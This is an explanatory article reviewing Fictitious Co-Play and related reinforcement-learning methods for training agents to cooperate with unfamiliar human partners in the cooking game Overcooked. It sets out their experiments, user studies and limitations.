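# Fictitious Co-Play: Training AI Agents to Cooperate with People without Human Data

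## Why do agents trained with copies of themselves fail with people?

Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) is a method for training an AI agent to cooperate with people it has never met, without recordings of human play. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) at the AI company DeepMind introduced it in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. FCP uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually changes its policy (its rule for choosing an action in each situation) to earn more. In FCP the agent learns alongside a varied set of simulated partners. Strouse and colleagues developed the method because other researchers had found that the most successful way of training agents to play games produced poor teammates.

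In self-play, an agent trains only with copies of itself. This method needs no human examples and has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker. Those are competitive games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Cooking a meal with somebody is closer to a common-payoff game, in which all players receive the same reward.

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) explains why self-play works differently in competitive and common-payoff games. In a competitive game, an agent gets more reward whenever it finds a weakness in its copy, so training keeps producing new situations. In a common-payoff game, the two copies stop exploring alternatives once they find a strategy that works, because neither can get more reward by changing alone.

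Agents trained with copies of themselves often settle on a convention, an arbitrary choice that works only if both partners make it. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, take the idea from the philosopher David Lewis, who described a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that solves a coordination problem. The standard example is swerving to avoid a collision, where left works as well as right if the other party makes the matching choice. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that robots that learn by self-play pick a side at random, so robots from separate training runs would crash half the time.

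An agent should learn a best response, the policy that earns the most reward on average with a given partner or set of partners. In self-play, the agent learns a good response only to itself, and people play differently.

### When the partner makes a mistake

An agent trained with copies of itself can still play chess well against people who play differently from those copies. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) used two small decision trees to explain why this difference matters in a cooperative cooking game. In each tree, the agent goes left or right, then the human goes left or right, and the branch they reach determines the payoff.

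In the competitive tree, the human tries to keep the agent's payoff low. The agent plans for the worst case and goes right, which gets it 3 against a perfect opponent and 7 if the human makes a mistake. A policy that is safe against a perfect opponent is safe against any opponent, since mistakes by the opponent can only help the agent.

In the common-payoff tree, the agent and the human both want the highest payoff, which is 8. The agent goes left because a perfect partner would then choose the branch that leads to 8. The human picks the wrong branch and both get 1, the lowest payoff available, so assuming a perfect partner does not guarantee the agent anything better.

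Mixed teams of humans and AI agents had done well in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag, which was some evidence against this gloomy view. Carroll and colleagues replied that those agents may have been so good individually that coordination hardly mattered. To test this, they needed a game in which individual skill would not be enough.

### Overcooked

They built one from the commercial video game Overcooked. Two chefs on a small grid put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving point. Each soup earns both players 20 points, and they try to deliver as many as possible before time runs out. At each step, a player can move in one of four directions, stand still or interact with whatever is in front of them, for example by picking up an onion or putting it on a counter. Strouse and colleagues later rebuilt the game with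 tomatoes and kept the same five kitchens.

| Kitchen | Layout | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | One small shared space | Moving without blocking each other |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Two rooms, one handy for serving and the other handy for filling pots | Dividing the work to suit each player's position |
| Coordination Ring | A narrow loop | Both going clockwise or both going anticlockwise |
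| Forced Coordination | Two rooms, with ingredients and dishes in one and pots and serving point in the other | A joint plan, since neither player can finish a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | A loop around a counter | Finding the less obvious plan of passing onions across the counter |

Over 700 papers use the game to study cooperation with new partners, according to Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*.

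### Training with a clone of human play

Carroll and colleagues proposed to fix the mismatch by training the agent with a model of a human. They recorded pairs of people playing together online, about 16 usable games per kitchen, and divided the games into two halves. On each half they trained a model by behavioural cloning, in which the model learns to predict the recorded human actions from the state of the kitchen. One model became the agent's training partner, and the other, called the human proxy, stood in for a person at test time.

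Next they trained an agent by reinforcement learning with the first clone as its partner, which makes it an approximate best response to cloned human play. According to the paper's appendices, agents that trained with a competent clone from the start tended to let it do all the cooking, so in four of the five kitchens the researchers began with self-play and phased the clone in.

The paper compared its agents with agents trained by two other methods that use no human data, self-play and population-based training. In population-based training, several agents practise with one another, and altered copies of the best replace the worst.

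In simulation, both kinds of agent scored very well with their own training partners but far worse with the human proxy, with which they struggled to match a plain clone. The human-aware agent did much better with the proxy. The proxy's clumsiness alone could not explain the gap, because an agent trained with the proxy itself scored even higher with it.

Carroll and colleagues then tested the agents with real people, recruiting 60 users on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for online piecework. Each person played all five kitchens with only one type of agent. The type of agent significantly affected the score (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). The human-aware agent scored higher than the agents trained by self-play (p = .01) and population-based training (p < .01). It had the highest score in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of the other two agents in the rest.

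The effect was weaker with people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues guessed that people, unlike the proxy, learn an agent's habits during a game and adapt to them, which helps the most rigid agents most. The result also depended somewhat on which games were counted. The team had removed 41 games, some of them broken and others in which the human mostly got in the agent's way to see what would happen. When an appendix analyzes all the data, the lead over population-based training remains significant (p < .01), but the lead over self-play just misses significance (p = .06). I would not put much weight on which side of that threshold a result falls, but the user study is clearly weaker evidence than the simulations.

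In Coordination Ring, the self-play agents usually relied on both players moving in one direction during a given part of the task. People didn't follow this convention, so the two kept colliding until the human gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot and waited for a soup from it while the human filled the bottom one. The human-aware agent used both pots and could either lead or follow.

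In the paper's discussion, Carroll and colleagues made two suggestions that were important for later work. They proposed including several human models in a training population, and added that the models need not be accurate as long as together they cover the range of possible human behaviour. If that is right, covering that range matters more than making each model realistic, which raises the question of whether the models need human data at all.

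Carroll and colleagues also considered another explanation for their result. A clone of human players behaves more randomly than a self-play partner, so an agent trained with it encounters a wider variety of situations. The whole benefit might come from that variety rather than from the clone's resemblance to people. They thought this unlikely for two reasons. Population-based training should also expose agents to more situations, yet its agents still failed. Planning programs, which can work out a move from any situation, also failed when they assumed an ideal partner.

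The argument from population-based training is weak because the population had only three members, and Strouse and colleagues later suggested that such a small group may have lost its diversity. The planners are better evidence, though they ran in only two kitchens, and a planner with a slightly wrong human model got stuck in loops. Carroll and colleagues did not settle the question, but they identified a relevant experiment, self-play across arbitrary kitchens, which Jha and colleagues ran six years later.

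### Other-play

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, addressed the conventions directly and used no human data. Their method starts from the symmetries of a game, which are ways of relabelling its situations and actions that leave everything of substance unchanged. For example, Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own, and swapping red and blue throughout leaves the game the same. Arbitrary conventions depend on a choice between such equivalent labels, because nothing in the rules favours one over another.

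Write J(π₁, π₂) for the average reward when the two players follow policies π₁ and π₂. The two training objectives are then:

- Self-play: maximise J(π₁, π₂).
- Other-play: maximise the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)), where φ is a symmetry drawn at random.

The agent practises with a partner that follows the same policy under scrambled labels. A signal such as "red means play your newest card" is useless if the partner may have learned it with blue instead of red, so the agent is rewarded only for behaviour that still works when the labels are scrambled.

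A one-shot game illustrates the problem. Two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating, and they get a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the other. Self-play agents always settle on one of the nine and earn 1.0 in training, but two agents from independent runs match only about one time in nine, for an expected reward of 0.11. Other-play treats the nine equal levers as interchangeable, so choosing any of them is also worth 0.11. Relabelling can't swap the 0.9 lever with another because no other lever has the same reward, so every other-play agent chooses it and earns 0.9.

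The idea also worked in Hanabi, where the top score is 25. Agents from a strong self-play method averaged 23.97 with their own training partners and 2.52 in cross-play, a test that pairs agents from separate training runs. Adding other-play raised the cross-play score to 15.32, and adding an extra training task as well raised it to 22.07. In a trial with 20 members of a board game club, people averaged 15.75 with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

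Other-play requires someone to know the symmetries beforehand and supply them. That is easy for the colours of cards, much harder for a busy simulated kitchen, and harder still for a real one. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) reduces this requirement by learning a broader class of symmetries from play. Its Hanabi agents scored 21.64 in cross-play, against 8.61 for agents with the known symmetries, although success depends heavily on the policies from which the symmetries are learned. Treutlein and colleagues showed that even with symmetries removed, other-play can arrive at several equally good policies that are incompatible with one another.

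### Two meanings of zero-shot coordination

Both lines of work aim at zero-shot coordination, meaning cooperation with a partner never met in training. The term has two senses, and confusing them makes the results hard to compare. In the strict sense, used by Hu and colleagues, designers agree on a training method, apply it independently and then pair their agents, so each agent meets a new partner that learned in the same way. Strouse and colleagues use the term for cooperation with any new partner, including a person, and treat it as another name for ad-hoc team play. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two terms and reserves "ad-hoc teamplay" for partners who may have learned by some other method.

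The lever game shows that the difference is real. Partners trained by self-play never pull the 0.9 lever, so an agent that pulls it with them earns nothing. Treutlein and colleagues note that a best response to such partners would choose among the 1.0 levers. With a partner trained by other-play, the 0.9 lever is the right choice, so no single policy is best for both kinds of partner.

An agent that cooperates well with separately trained copies of itself can still do poorly with people. The self-play agent in the board game club trial had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, but it scored only 9.15 with people.

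FCP aims at the broad sense, and its agent is a best response to a population of self-play partners. This would work poorly in the lever game, where the agent could only guess which lever its partner favoured. In Overcooked, the agent can see within a few steps which way round the ring its partner is walking, and go the same way.

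## How does Fictitious Co-Play work, and what did its experiments find?

DJ Strouse and Richard Everett contributed equally to FCP, and their co-authors were Kevin McKee, Matt Botvinick and Edward Hughes. Strouse studied theoretical neuroscience and completed a physics PhD at Princeton in 2018, according to the Krell Institute's *Daniel Strouse* page.

A person may follow different conventions from an agent's training partners, and may be much better or worse at the game. Strouse and colleagues designed FCP to give the agent practice with both differences.

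### Building the partners

The researchers first trained 32 agents by self-play, differing only in their random seed, which determines the starting values of an agent's neural network. FCP uses the arbitrary conventions that make self-play agents poor partners for people. Because the 32 agents never meet during training, some can settle on walking clockwise and others on walking anticlockwise, so an agent that practises with all of them can't rely on either direction.

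Many people are less skilled than the 32 fully trained agents, so the researchers also used checkpoints, which are frozen copies of an agent saved during training. They saved 100 checkpoints per agent, one every 10 million steps, and kept three: the untrained agent (which acts more or less at random), the checkpoint whose reward was closest to half of the final reward, and the fully trained agent. This produced a population of 96 partners. The weaker partners required no extra training, because every agent passes through those skill levels as it learns.

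Next, the researchers trained one new agent, the FCP agent, with this population. Each game pairs it with a partner drawn at random, with all 96 equally likely. With J again standing for average reward, and p₁ to p₉₆ for the partners, FCP looks for the policy π that maximises

(1/96) × [J(π, p₁) + J(π, p₂) + … + J(π, p₉₆)].

That policy is the best response to the population as a whole. Unlike other-play, FCP doesn't need a list of symmetries. It relies on chance to produce different conventions, so it may miss some. If one strategy is much easier to learn than another, all 32 agents may learn the easier one.

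The 96 partners no longer learn. They still react to what happens in the kitchen, but their strategies stay fixed, so the new agent can earn more reward only by adapting to them. If the partners kept learning, both sides could converge on a shared convention. This tends to happen in population play, where a group of agents train with one another. The shared reward encourages them all to play the same way, and the group ends up little more varied than a single self-play agent.

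The FCP agent does not learn during a test game, because its network stays fixed. But it has a short-term memory, a component called an LSTM, which lets its next action depend on what its partner has done so far.

The name comes from fictitious play, a learning rule that G. W. Brown published in 1951. A player following this rule counts an opponent's past moves and chooses the best reply, assuming the opponent will keep mixing moves in the same proportions. Researchers later adapted the idea to competitive games by training agents with their own past versions. This prevents cycling, in which an agent keeps learning to beat its latest opponent and forgets how to beat earlier ones, as in an endless round of rock, paper, scissors. FCP uses old versions because they play like beginners, not to prevent cycling, which isn't the problem in a shared kitchen.

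### Followers and other followers

A repeated version of the lever game, which Strouse and colleagues did not run, illustrates what this kind of training prepares an agent for. Suppose two players play Hu and colleagues' game for ten rounds instead of one, and after each round they see which lever the other pulled. To keep the arithmetic simple, both ignore the 0.9 lever and start with one of the nine levers that pay 1 point.

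If a partner never changes lever, as may be true of a self-play agent, the best response is to copy the partner's last lever. An agent that does this has a 1/9 chance of matching in the first round and always matches in the remaining nine, so its expected score is 9 + 1/9, or about 9.1 points. An agent that always kept to its own lever would have an expected score of 10 × 1/9, or about 1.1.

Two copiers that trained independently have a 1/9 chance of choosing the same lever in round one. If they do, they stay there and score 10 points. Otherwise, each moves to the lever the other just left, and they keep swapping levers without ever scoring. Their expected score is about 1.1 points, the same as for two stubborn agents.

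Players could fix this by tossing a coin after each mismatch to decide whether to copy or stay. Two players who did this would expect about 8.2 points. A coin-tosser would also expect about 8.2 with a stubborn partner, which is 0.9 less than a pure copier gets. Training only with stubborn partners therefore rewards copying more than coin-tossing, so the agent learns to follow but not to reach agreement with another follower.

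Treutlein and colleagues analysed a related game with two levers and two rounds, in which a match scores 1 and a mismatch scores -1. Players who fail to match in round one should choose at random in round two. Players who do match will match again if both repeat their lever or both switch. But a player who repeats will always mismatch with one who switches, so seeing a partner's last move is not enough to determine what to do next.

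Researchers still use repeated lever games. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes one for large language models in which all the levers give the same reward. Each player sees the levers numbered in its own random order, so the players can't coordinate by choosing lever 1.

People lead at some moments and follow at others, so we can't use the lever game to predict how well an FCP agent will do with them. But the game does show why two separately trained FCP agents might fail to work together even if each does well with people. Strouse and colleagues tested their agent with people, a human proxy and self-play agents, but did not report pairing it with a separately trained FCP agent.

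### Tests with simulated partners

Strouse and colleagues compared FCP with self-play, population play among 32 agents, and training with a model that imitates human players. They used the same learning algorithm and network design for every agent, so that only the training partners differed.

Each agent then played Overcooked with three kinds of new partners. The first was a human proxy, a model trained to imitate recordings of human play that the researchers had kept out of the agents' training. The second was a varied set of 60 self-play agents, and the third was a set of untrained agents. FCP outscored the other three methods with every kind of partner in every kitchen.

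The result with the human proxy is the most impressive. One of FCP's rivals had trained with a clone made in the same way from the other half of the human data, which should have given it an advantage, but FCP still did better. FCP had the advantage with the other two groups because it had trained with self-play agents at various stages of training. Strouse and colleagues acknowledged this advantage for the untrained partners, but were surprised by how badly the other methods did.

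The researchers also changed the partner population to find out which kinds of variety mattered. In one version they removed the past checkpoints, leaving only the 32 fully trained agents. In another they varied the partners' architecture, giving some no memory and some much smaller networks. The table gives the average number of soups per game across the five kitchens.

| Test partner | Standard FCP | No past checkpoints | Varied architectures | Varied architectures, no past checkpoints |
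|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Including past checkpoints among the training partners made by far the biggest difference. An untrained partner contributes little and gets in the way, so the agent has to do most of the work and walk around it. With an untrained partner, an agent trained only with experts delivered about one soup per game, compared with 8.6 for standard FCP. Varying the partners' architectures helped only when past checkpoints were not included.

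Strouse and colleagues then varied the number of self-play agents from which they built the population, and tested each resulting FCP agent with the human proxy:

| Self-play agents | Soups per game |
|---|---|
| 4 | 8.4 |
| 8 | 9.1 |
| 16 | 10.2 |
| 32 | 10.6 |
| 64 | 10.4 |
| 128 | 10.8 |

The gains level off at about 32. Beyond that, the differences are smaller than the variation between training runs, so the researchers chose 32.

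Across the two tables, training with 12 partners (three checkpoints from each of four self-play agents) led to 8.4 soups per game, while training with 32 different experts led to 4.7. In this game, a range of skill among partners seems to matter much more than a large number of conventions. The experiment can't show exactly why. Unskilled partners may teach an agent to help a beginner, or they may simply expose it to more varied situations.

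### The study with people

Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that finds participants for research. After a tutorial and a practice game, each person played 20 one-minute games, four in each kitchen, with a different type of agent each time. Unlike in the study by Carroll and colleagues, every participant played with agents from every training method, so differences in individual skill could not easily distort the comparison.

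Participants earned a flat $4 plus a 10-cent bonus for each soup. The average bonus was $6.74, which works out to about 67 soups per participant, or between three and four per game.

Teams with the FCP agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with any other agent. The t values, which measure the size of the gap relative to its statistical uncertainty, were t(1707) = 7.8 for the comparison with the agent trained with cloned human play, 8.2 for population play, and 12.3 for self-play (p < 0.001 for all three). FCP did at least about as well as the others in every individual kitchen, and it also easily beat the version without past checkpoints (t(797) = 14.4).

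After every two games, participants reported which of their last two partners they preferred and how strongly. The paper's abstract describes a strong preference for FCP over all the other agents, but the statistics support that description only for the comparison with self-play (p < 0.001). The preference over population play was less certain (p = 0.011), and the preference over the agent trained with cloned human play was barely significant (p = 0.047). The researchers adjusted their tests of soup deliveries for multiple comparisons. They describe no such adjustment for preferences, and the last result would not be significant after a standard one. In two kitchens, Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, participants sometimes preferred other agents to FCP.

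The preferences are still useful because they don't simply follow the score. Teams with the population-play agent delivered about as many soups as teams with the clone-trained agent, yet people clearly preferred the clone-trained agent (p = 0.003). Perhaps training with models cloned from human play makes an agent more pleasant to work with in ways that don't affect the number of deliveries. That could also explain why FCP had a large lead over the clone-trained agent in soups but only a narrow lead in preference.

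The researchers examined the recorded games to see why FCP did well. The FCP agent moved in 35% of time steps, more than any other agent in every kitchen except Forced Coordination. They took this to suggest that it collided with people less often, although movement is only an indirect measure of that. People moved rarely. Agents trained by self-play or population play get little experience with a partner who stands still, whereas agents trained with FCP's weaker partners or with models that imitate people do get that experience.

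Pot use is more direct evidence. In kitchens with two pots, the researchers measured how unevenly each player used them, on a scale from 0 for equal use to 1 for using only one pot. People scored 0.14 and the FCP agent scored 0.11, so the agent used one pot about 55.5% of the time. Every other agent used one pot much more than the other. Carroll and colleagues had seen the same rigidity in their self-play agents.

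Participants' comments are consistent with this. One wrote that some partners knew to move around them, while others "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way". Another, who moved slowly, liked partners who accepted tomatoes and plates handed to them. The paper does not say which agents these comments were about, so they are weak evidence for FCP.

### Is the comparison with human data fair?

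FCP's most striking result is that it beat an agent that had trained with a model of human play. Strouse and colleagues did not use the original agents from Carroll and colleagues' study. They said that their version of the game was probably not a perfect copy, and they trained new agents in a different way:

- Their learning algorithm was V-MPO, where Carroll and colleagues had used PPO.
- Each agent saw the kitchen as an image centred on itself. The earlier agents received a top-down representation of the whole kitchen. A self-centred view can help an agent cope with new situations.
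- They trained one agent to play in all five kitchens, where Carroll and colleagues had trained one per kitchen.
- They had 12,000 steps of human play per kitchen for their clones, compared with 18,000 in the earlier study.

Most of these differences rule out a direct comparison of scores between the two papers, but they don't explain FCP's lead, because its rivals in the new study used the same algorithm and the same view. The smaller amount of human data is an exception because it could hurt only the agent that depended on it. Strouse and colleagues reported no noticeable drop in performance. Their clones did better than the earlier ones in three kitchens and worse in Counter Circuit and Forced Coordination.

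A bigger limitation is that the FCP agent trained with 96 partners, while the agent it was compared with trained with a single model of human play. The experiment shows that a large and varied simulated population can be better than one such model, but not that human data would be useless in a population of the same size. Strouse and colleagues suggested combining varied partners with human-like ones.

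Rohin Shah, a co-author of the earlier Overcooked study, distinguished in the *Alignment Newsletter* between training an agent for the exact task, here playing with people, and training it for a broader task that includes the exact one. FCP trains for the broader task. Its agent will not learn the quirks of human players, which a human-aware agent could in theory exploit to work more efficiently. Shah considered it an open question which approach would produce more useful agents, and noted that developers could train broadly first and then specialise.

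A small replication had a less favourable result. *Fictional Co-Play for Human-Agent Collaboration* (Ordonez, 2022), a bachelor's project at Delft University of Technology, tested a simplified version of FCP. It used Carroll and colleagues' code because Strouse and colleagues had not released theirs. When paired with the human proxy in Cramped Room, the simplified FCP agent did slightly better than agents trained with self-play or population-based training, but worse than the agent trained with cloned human play. Its scores also varied widely between training runs.

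This result is weak evidence against FCP. Ordonez had one consumer graphics card, used about 25 million training steps in total and gave the agent no memory, so it could not react to its partner's earlier behaviour. The clone-trained agent had also practised with a partner very similar to the one in the test. Still, the result suggests that FCP's large advantage may depend on plenty of training.

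### The cost of avoiding human data

Strouse and colleagues trained each agent for a billion steps on one graphics processor (GPU), which took between three and eight days. The full method requires 33 such runs, 32 for the self-play agents and one for the FCP agent. They total about 33 billion steps and at least 99 days of GPU time, although the self-play agents can be trained in parallel.

For Overcooked, the researchers recorded only 25 games of 1,200 steps, a few hours of play at most, although the paper's abstract calls collecting human data "onerous and expensive". Training without human data, as FCP does, would be more useful in tasks where recordings are scarce, expensive or private.

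A suitable population may also be hardest to build for those tasks. Strouse and colleagues warned that training and selecting partners by hand takes time and lets researchers' biases shape the agent. They also thought that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large population to cover enough strategies. They proposed automating the search for variety, either by adapting the matchmaking systems that choose opponents in competitive training or by rewarding partners for behaving differently from one another.

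## Do more varied simulated partners make better teammates?

Unlike FCP, an earlier method rewarded partners for behaving differently from one another. Lupu, Hu and Foerster published it in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination* in May 2021, five months before FCP appeared.

### Rewarding partners for being different

Their method, TrajeDi, trains the partners and the new agent at the same time. With J again standing for average reward, π for the new agent and p₁ to pₙ for the partners, it maximises

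J(π, p₁) + … + J(π, pₙ) + J(p₁, p₁) + … + J(pₙ, pₙ) + J(π, π) + α × D(p₁, …, pₙ).

The J terms reward the new agent for playing well with every partner, and reward all the agents for playing well with copies of themselves. D measures how much the partners differ, and α sets the weight on D.

D is a generalised form of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart several probability distributions are. The divergence is calculated from entropy, which measures how unpredictable a choice is. If a player takes action a with probability p(a), the entropy is H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a). It is 0 for a player who always does the same thing, and ln 2 (about 0.69) for one who tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions. For a single decision, the divergence equals the entropy of the partners' average policy minus the average of their individual entropies. The divergence is high when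 each partner is predictable but different partners do different things.

TrajeDi applies this idea to whole trajectories, the full sequences of situations and actions in a game. This is a problem in long games, because two partners who differ in one trivial step already have different trajectories. TrajeDi addresses it with a setting γ, between 0 and 1. The measure compares entire games when γ is 1 and behaviour over shorter stretches when γ is lower.

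Lupu and colleagues tested TrajeDi on a one-step game in which one player picks a row and the other picks a column from a ten-by-ten grid. Ten cells give the full reward of 1. Two of them are in column 1, at rows 1 and 2, and the other eight each share no row or column with another full-reward cell. An agent that picks column 1 therefore gets the full reward with a partner that picks row 1 and with one that picks row 2. No other pair of different choices allows this, so rewarding partners for choosing differently steers training towards the one solution that separately trained agents can share.

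The researchers trained 50 new agents with TrajeDi, each with two partners. These agents did as well in cross-play as with their own copies. Agents trained with two partners but no reward for difference did only slightly better than chance, and no better than agents trained alone, because without that reward the group behaved like a single self-play agent.

In July, Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021) published a longer paper under the same title and tried the method on the card game Hanabi. TrajeDi agents scored higher in cross-play than both self-play agents and agents trained with a population whose members were not rewarded for differing from one another.

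### Rewarding an unpredictable population

Two months after FCP, *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2021) introduced MEP and tested it against FCP and TrajeDi. MEP rewards the entropy of the population's average policy. At each step, a partner earns the usual game reward plus a bonus of −α ln p̄(a), where p̄(a) is the average probability, across all the partners, of the action it took. The bonus is large for actions that the population rarely takes in that situation.

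A one-step game with two partners and two actions, left and right, shows how this differs from TrajeDi's measure:

| The two partners | Population entropy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Both always go left | 0 | 0 |
| One always goes left, the other always goes right | ln 2 | ln 2 |
| Both choose at random | ln 2 | 0 |

The average policy in both of the last two rows is half left and half right, so MEP's bonus is the same, even though the random partners don't differ from each other at all. In general, population entropy equals the divergence plus the partners' average individual entropy, so MEP rewards randomness within each partner as well as differences between partners.

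Zhao and colleagues wanted partners that were random individually and different from each other. They argued that a reward for randomness keeps each partner exploring and stops it from settling too early on one routine. They first considered adding up the partners' entropies and the differences between every pair, but that sum has no upper limit and is infinite for the pair in the second row. Population entropy never exceeds that sum, stays finite and takes less computation.

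However, high population entropy is hard to interpret, because it can come from partners that behave very differently from one another or from partners that act at random. In Counter Circuit, it reached 1.791 with the two largest bonuses that Zhao and colleagues tried. The maximum for the game's six actions is ln 6, or about 1.792, so on average the population chose almost evenly among all six. For most of their experiments, the researchers used a much smaller bonus, which had modest effects. In Coordination Ring, population entropy was slightly lower with it (0.840) than without it (0.878).

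MEP also changes how often the new agent meets each partner. Under FCP's equal sampling, an agent can earn a good average score by doing well with easy partners and neglecting the rest. MEP ranks the partners from easiest to hardest, based on the agent's current scores with them, and chooses each with a probability proportional to the cube of its rank. With 15 partners, the hardest one appears in about 23% of games, compared with 7% under equal sampling. The ranking treats a partner with an unfamiliar convention the same as one who is bad at the game, so the agent probably gets a lot of practice with beginners.

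When paired with a human proxy, MEP outscored FCP and TrajeDi in all five of the original Overcooked kitchens. Removing either the entropy bonus or the extra practice with difficult partners lowered its scores. When paired with people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, MEP had the highest average score across the kitchens, about the same as pairs of humans. Zhao and colleagues reported no significance tests for the results with people.

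Zhao and colleagues also tested a smaller version of FCP. They built its population from 10 self-play agents, twice as many as MEP's 5 but far fewer than the 32 in the original study. They trained each of MEP's partners for 11 million steps, whereas Strouse and colleagues had used a billion. The comparison is good evidence that MEP makes better use of limited computing power, but weaker evidence about which method is better when computing power is plentiful.

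### Partners who want something else

All these partners still try to deliver as many soups as possible. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) objected that people often have their own preferences, even when a game gives them a clear goal.

"Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased" introduced a kitchen called Distant Tomato, where players can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes, but the tomatoes are farther away. Every partner in the FCP population learned to make only onion soup because it takes fewer moves, so the FCP agent did too. When a person started a tomato soup, the agent added onions to it and produced a worthless mixture.

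Their remedy, Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), gives partners different goals. Two agents train together. One earns the normal game reward, and the other earns a reward hidden from its teammate. This hidden reward is a weighted sum of events, such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup, and the researchers draw the weights at random. A partner with a negative weight on onions and a positive weight on tomatoes will cook tomatoes even though this earns fewer points. The researchers then discard partners that behave too much like others and train a new agent with the rest.

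Yu and colleagues proved that for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward would produce it. But the proof doesn't cover people who change their behaviour in response to the agent. It also allows any reward, while the practical method searches only weighted sums of events. Someone has to choose those events, and a list with no tomato events would never produce a partner who prefers tomatoes.

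In Overcooked, the HSP agent scored higher than the other agents when paired with models of human play, hand-written partners and people. The people also rated it the most helpful. Its lead was larger with the hand-written partners, which the researchers designed to have strong preferences.

### Generating new partners from old ones

Each of these methods produces a fixed list of partners. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces GAMMA, a method that replaces the list with a generative model, a neural network that learns from examples and then produces new ones.

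The researchers recorded 100,000 games between members of an existing population, such as FCP's. They trained one part of a neural network to compress a player's behaviour into 16 numbers, and another part to predict the player's next action from those numbers and the game so far. Choosing a new set of 16 numbers creates a new partner, whose style may combine or fall between those in the recordings. The agent in training meets a new partner in every game.

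Liang and colleagues tested the method with 80 people recruited through Prolific. They used Counter Circuit and a harder version, Multi-strategy Counter, in which players can make onion or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient can ruin the pot. The table gives average points per one-minute game.

| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| FCP population | 26 | 34 |
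| GAMMA trained on the FCP population | 58 | 65 |
| MEP population | 76 | 64 |
| GAMMA trained on the MEP population | 81 | 88 |
| CoMeDi population | 57 | 27 |
| GAMMA trained on the CoMeDi population | 72 | 35 |
| Clone of human play | 54 | 85 |
| GAMMA trained on the MEP population and adjusted with human data | 91 | 93 |

GAMMA more than doubled FCP's score in Counter Circuit and nearly doubled it in Multi-strategy Counter. Its gain over MEP was large in Multi-strategy Counter but not statistically significant in Counter Circuit (p = 0.64). People who played with the GAMMA agent trained on FCP's population described it as logical and deliberate, and one noticed that it began leaving onions on the counter after the player had done so. Several described the plain FCP agent as inconsistent or in the way.

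In the CoMeDi rows, GAMMA was limited by recordings that lacked variety. CoMeDi trains each new partner to score badly with the earlier ones, which should produce incompatible conventions. But it also avoids pairs of partners that can leave the game in a hopeless state, as an onion cook and a tomato cook do when they share a pot. The CoMeDi population in Multi-strategy Counter therefore contained no tomato strategies. GAMMA can blend and extend the styles in its recordings, but it couldn't produce tomato strategies from recordings of onion soup alone.

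The study also reversed FCP's best-known result. In Multi-strategy Counter, an agent trained with a simple clone of human play scored 85, compared with 64 for MEP and 34 for FCP. FCP again trained with fewer partners than in the original study, 24 instead of 96, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. More likely, the clone covered strategies that self-play missed because it had learned from people who played this kitchen.

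Liang and colleagues built their best agent by taking the model trained on MEP's population, adjusting it with a small set of human games, and then generating partners centred on the region of human play. Their text reports that this agent led the strongest rivals by 60% and 43%, but the figures in their table give leads of only about 20% over MEP in Counter Circuit and 9% over the clone-trained agent in Multi-strategy Counter, and the 9% lead is not significant (p = 0.43). Still, moving the partners closer to human play helped without making them more spread out, which suggests that the kind of variety matters as well as the amount.

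### When the most varied population does worst

If variety itself made better teammates, the population with the most varied behaviour should produce the best agent. Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in a workshop paper, *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination*.

They built a population with a quality-diversity search, which looks for many solutions that are both good and different. The search sorted teams by how many onions a player picked up, how many dishes it picked up and how many ingredients it put in the pot. It divided each count into ten ranges, which gave 1,000 combinations, and tried to find the highest-scoring team for each one.

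The researchers then trained a new agent with each of five populations, this one and four others, using the same learning algorithm. They tested the agents in six Overcooked kitchens with partners they had not trained with. The table shows averages across the kitchens. Coordination is the agent's score with these new partners, scaled so that results from different kitchens can be combined.

| Population | Range of skill | Variety of sub-tasks | Cost of swapping partners | Coordination |
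|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCP | 16.4 | 7.5 | 11.8 | 0.38 |
| MEP | 17.0 | 6.7 | 9.8 | 0.47 |
| TrajeDi | 16.2 | 7.2 | 6.6 | 0.46 |
| HSP | 14.3 | 8.6 | 32.8 | 0.51 |
| Quality-diversity search | 4.8 | 10.3 | −8.6 | 0.24 |

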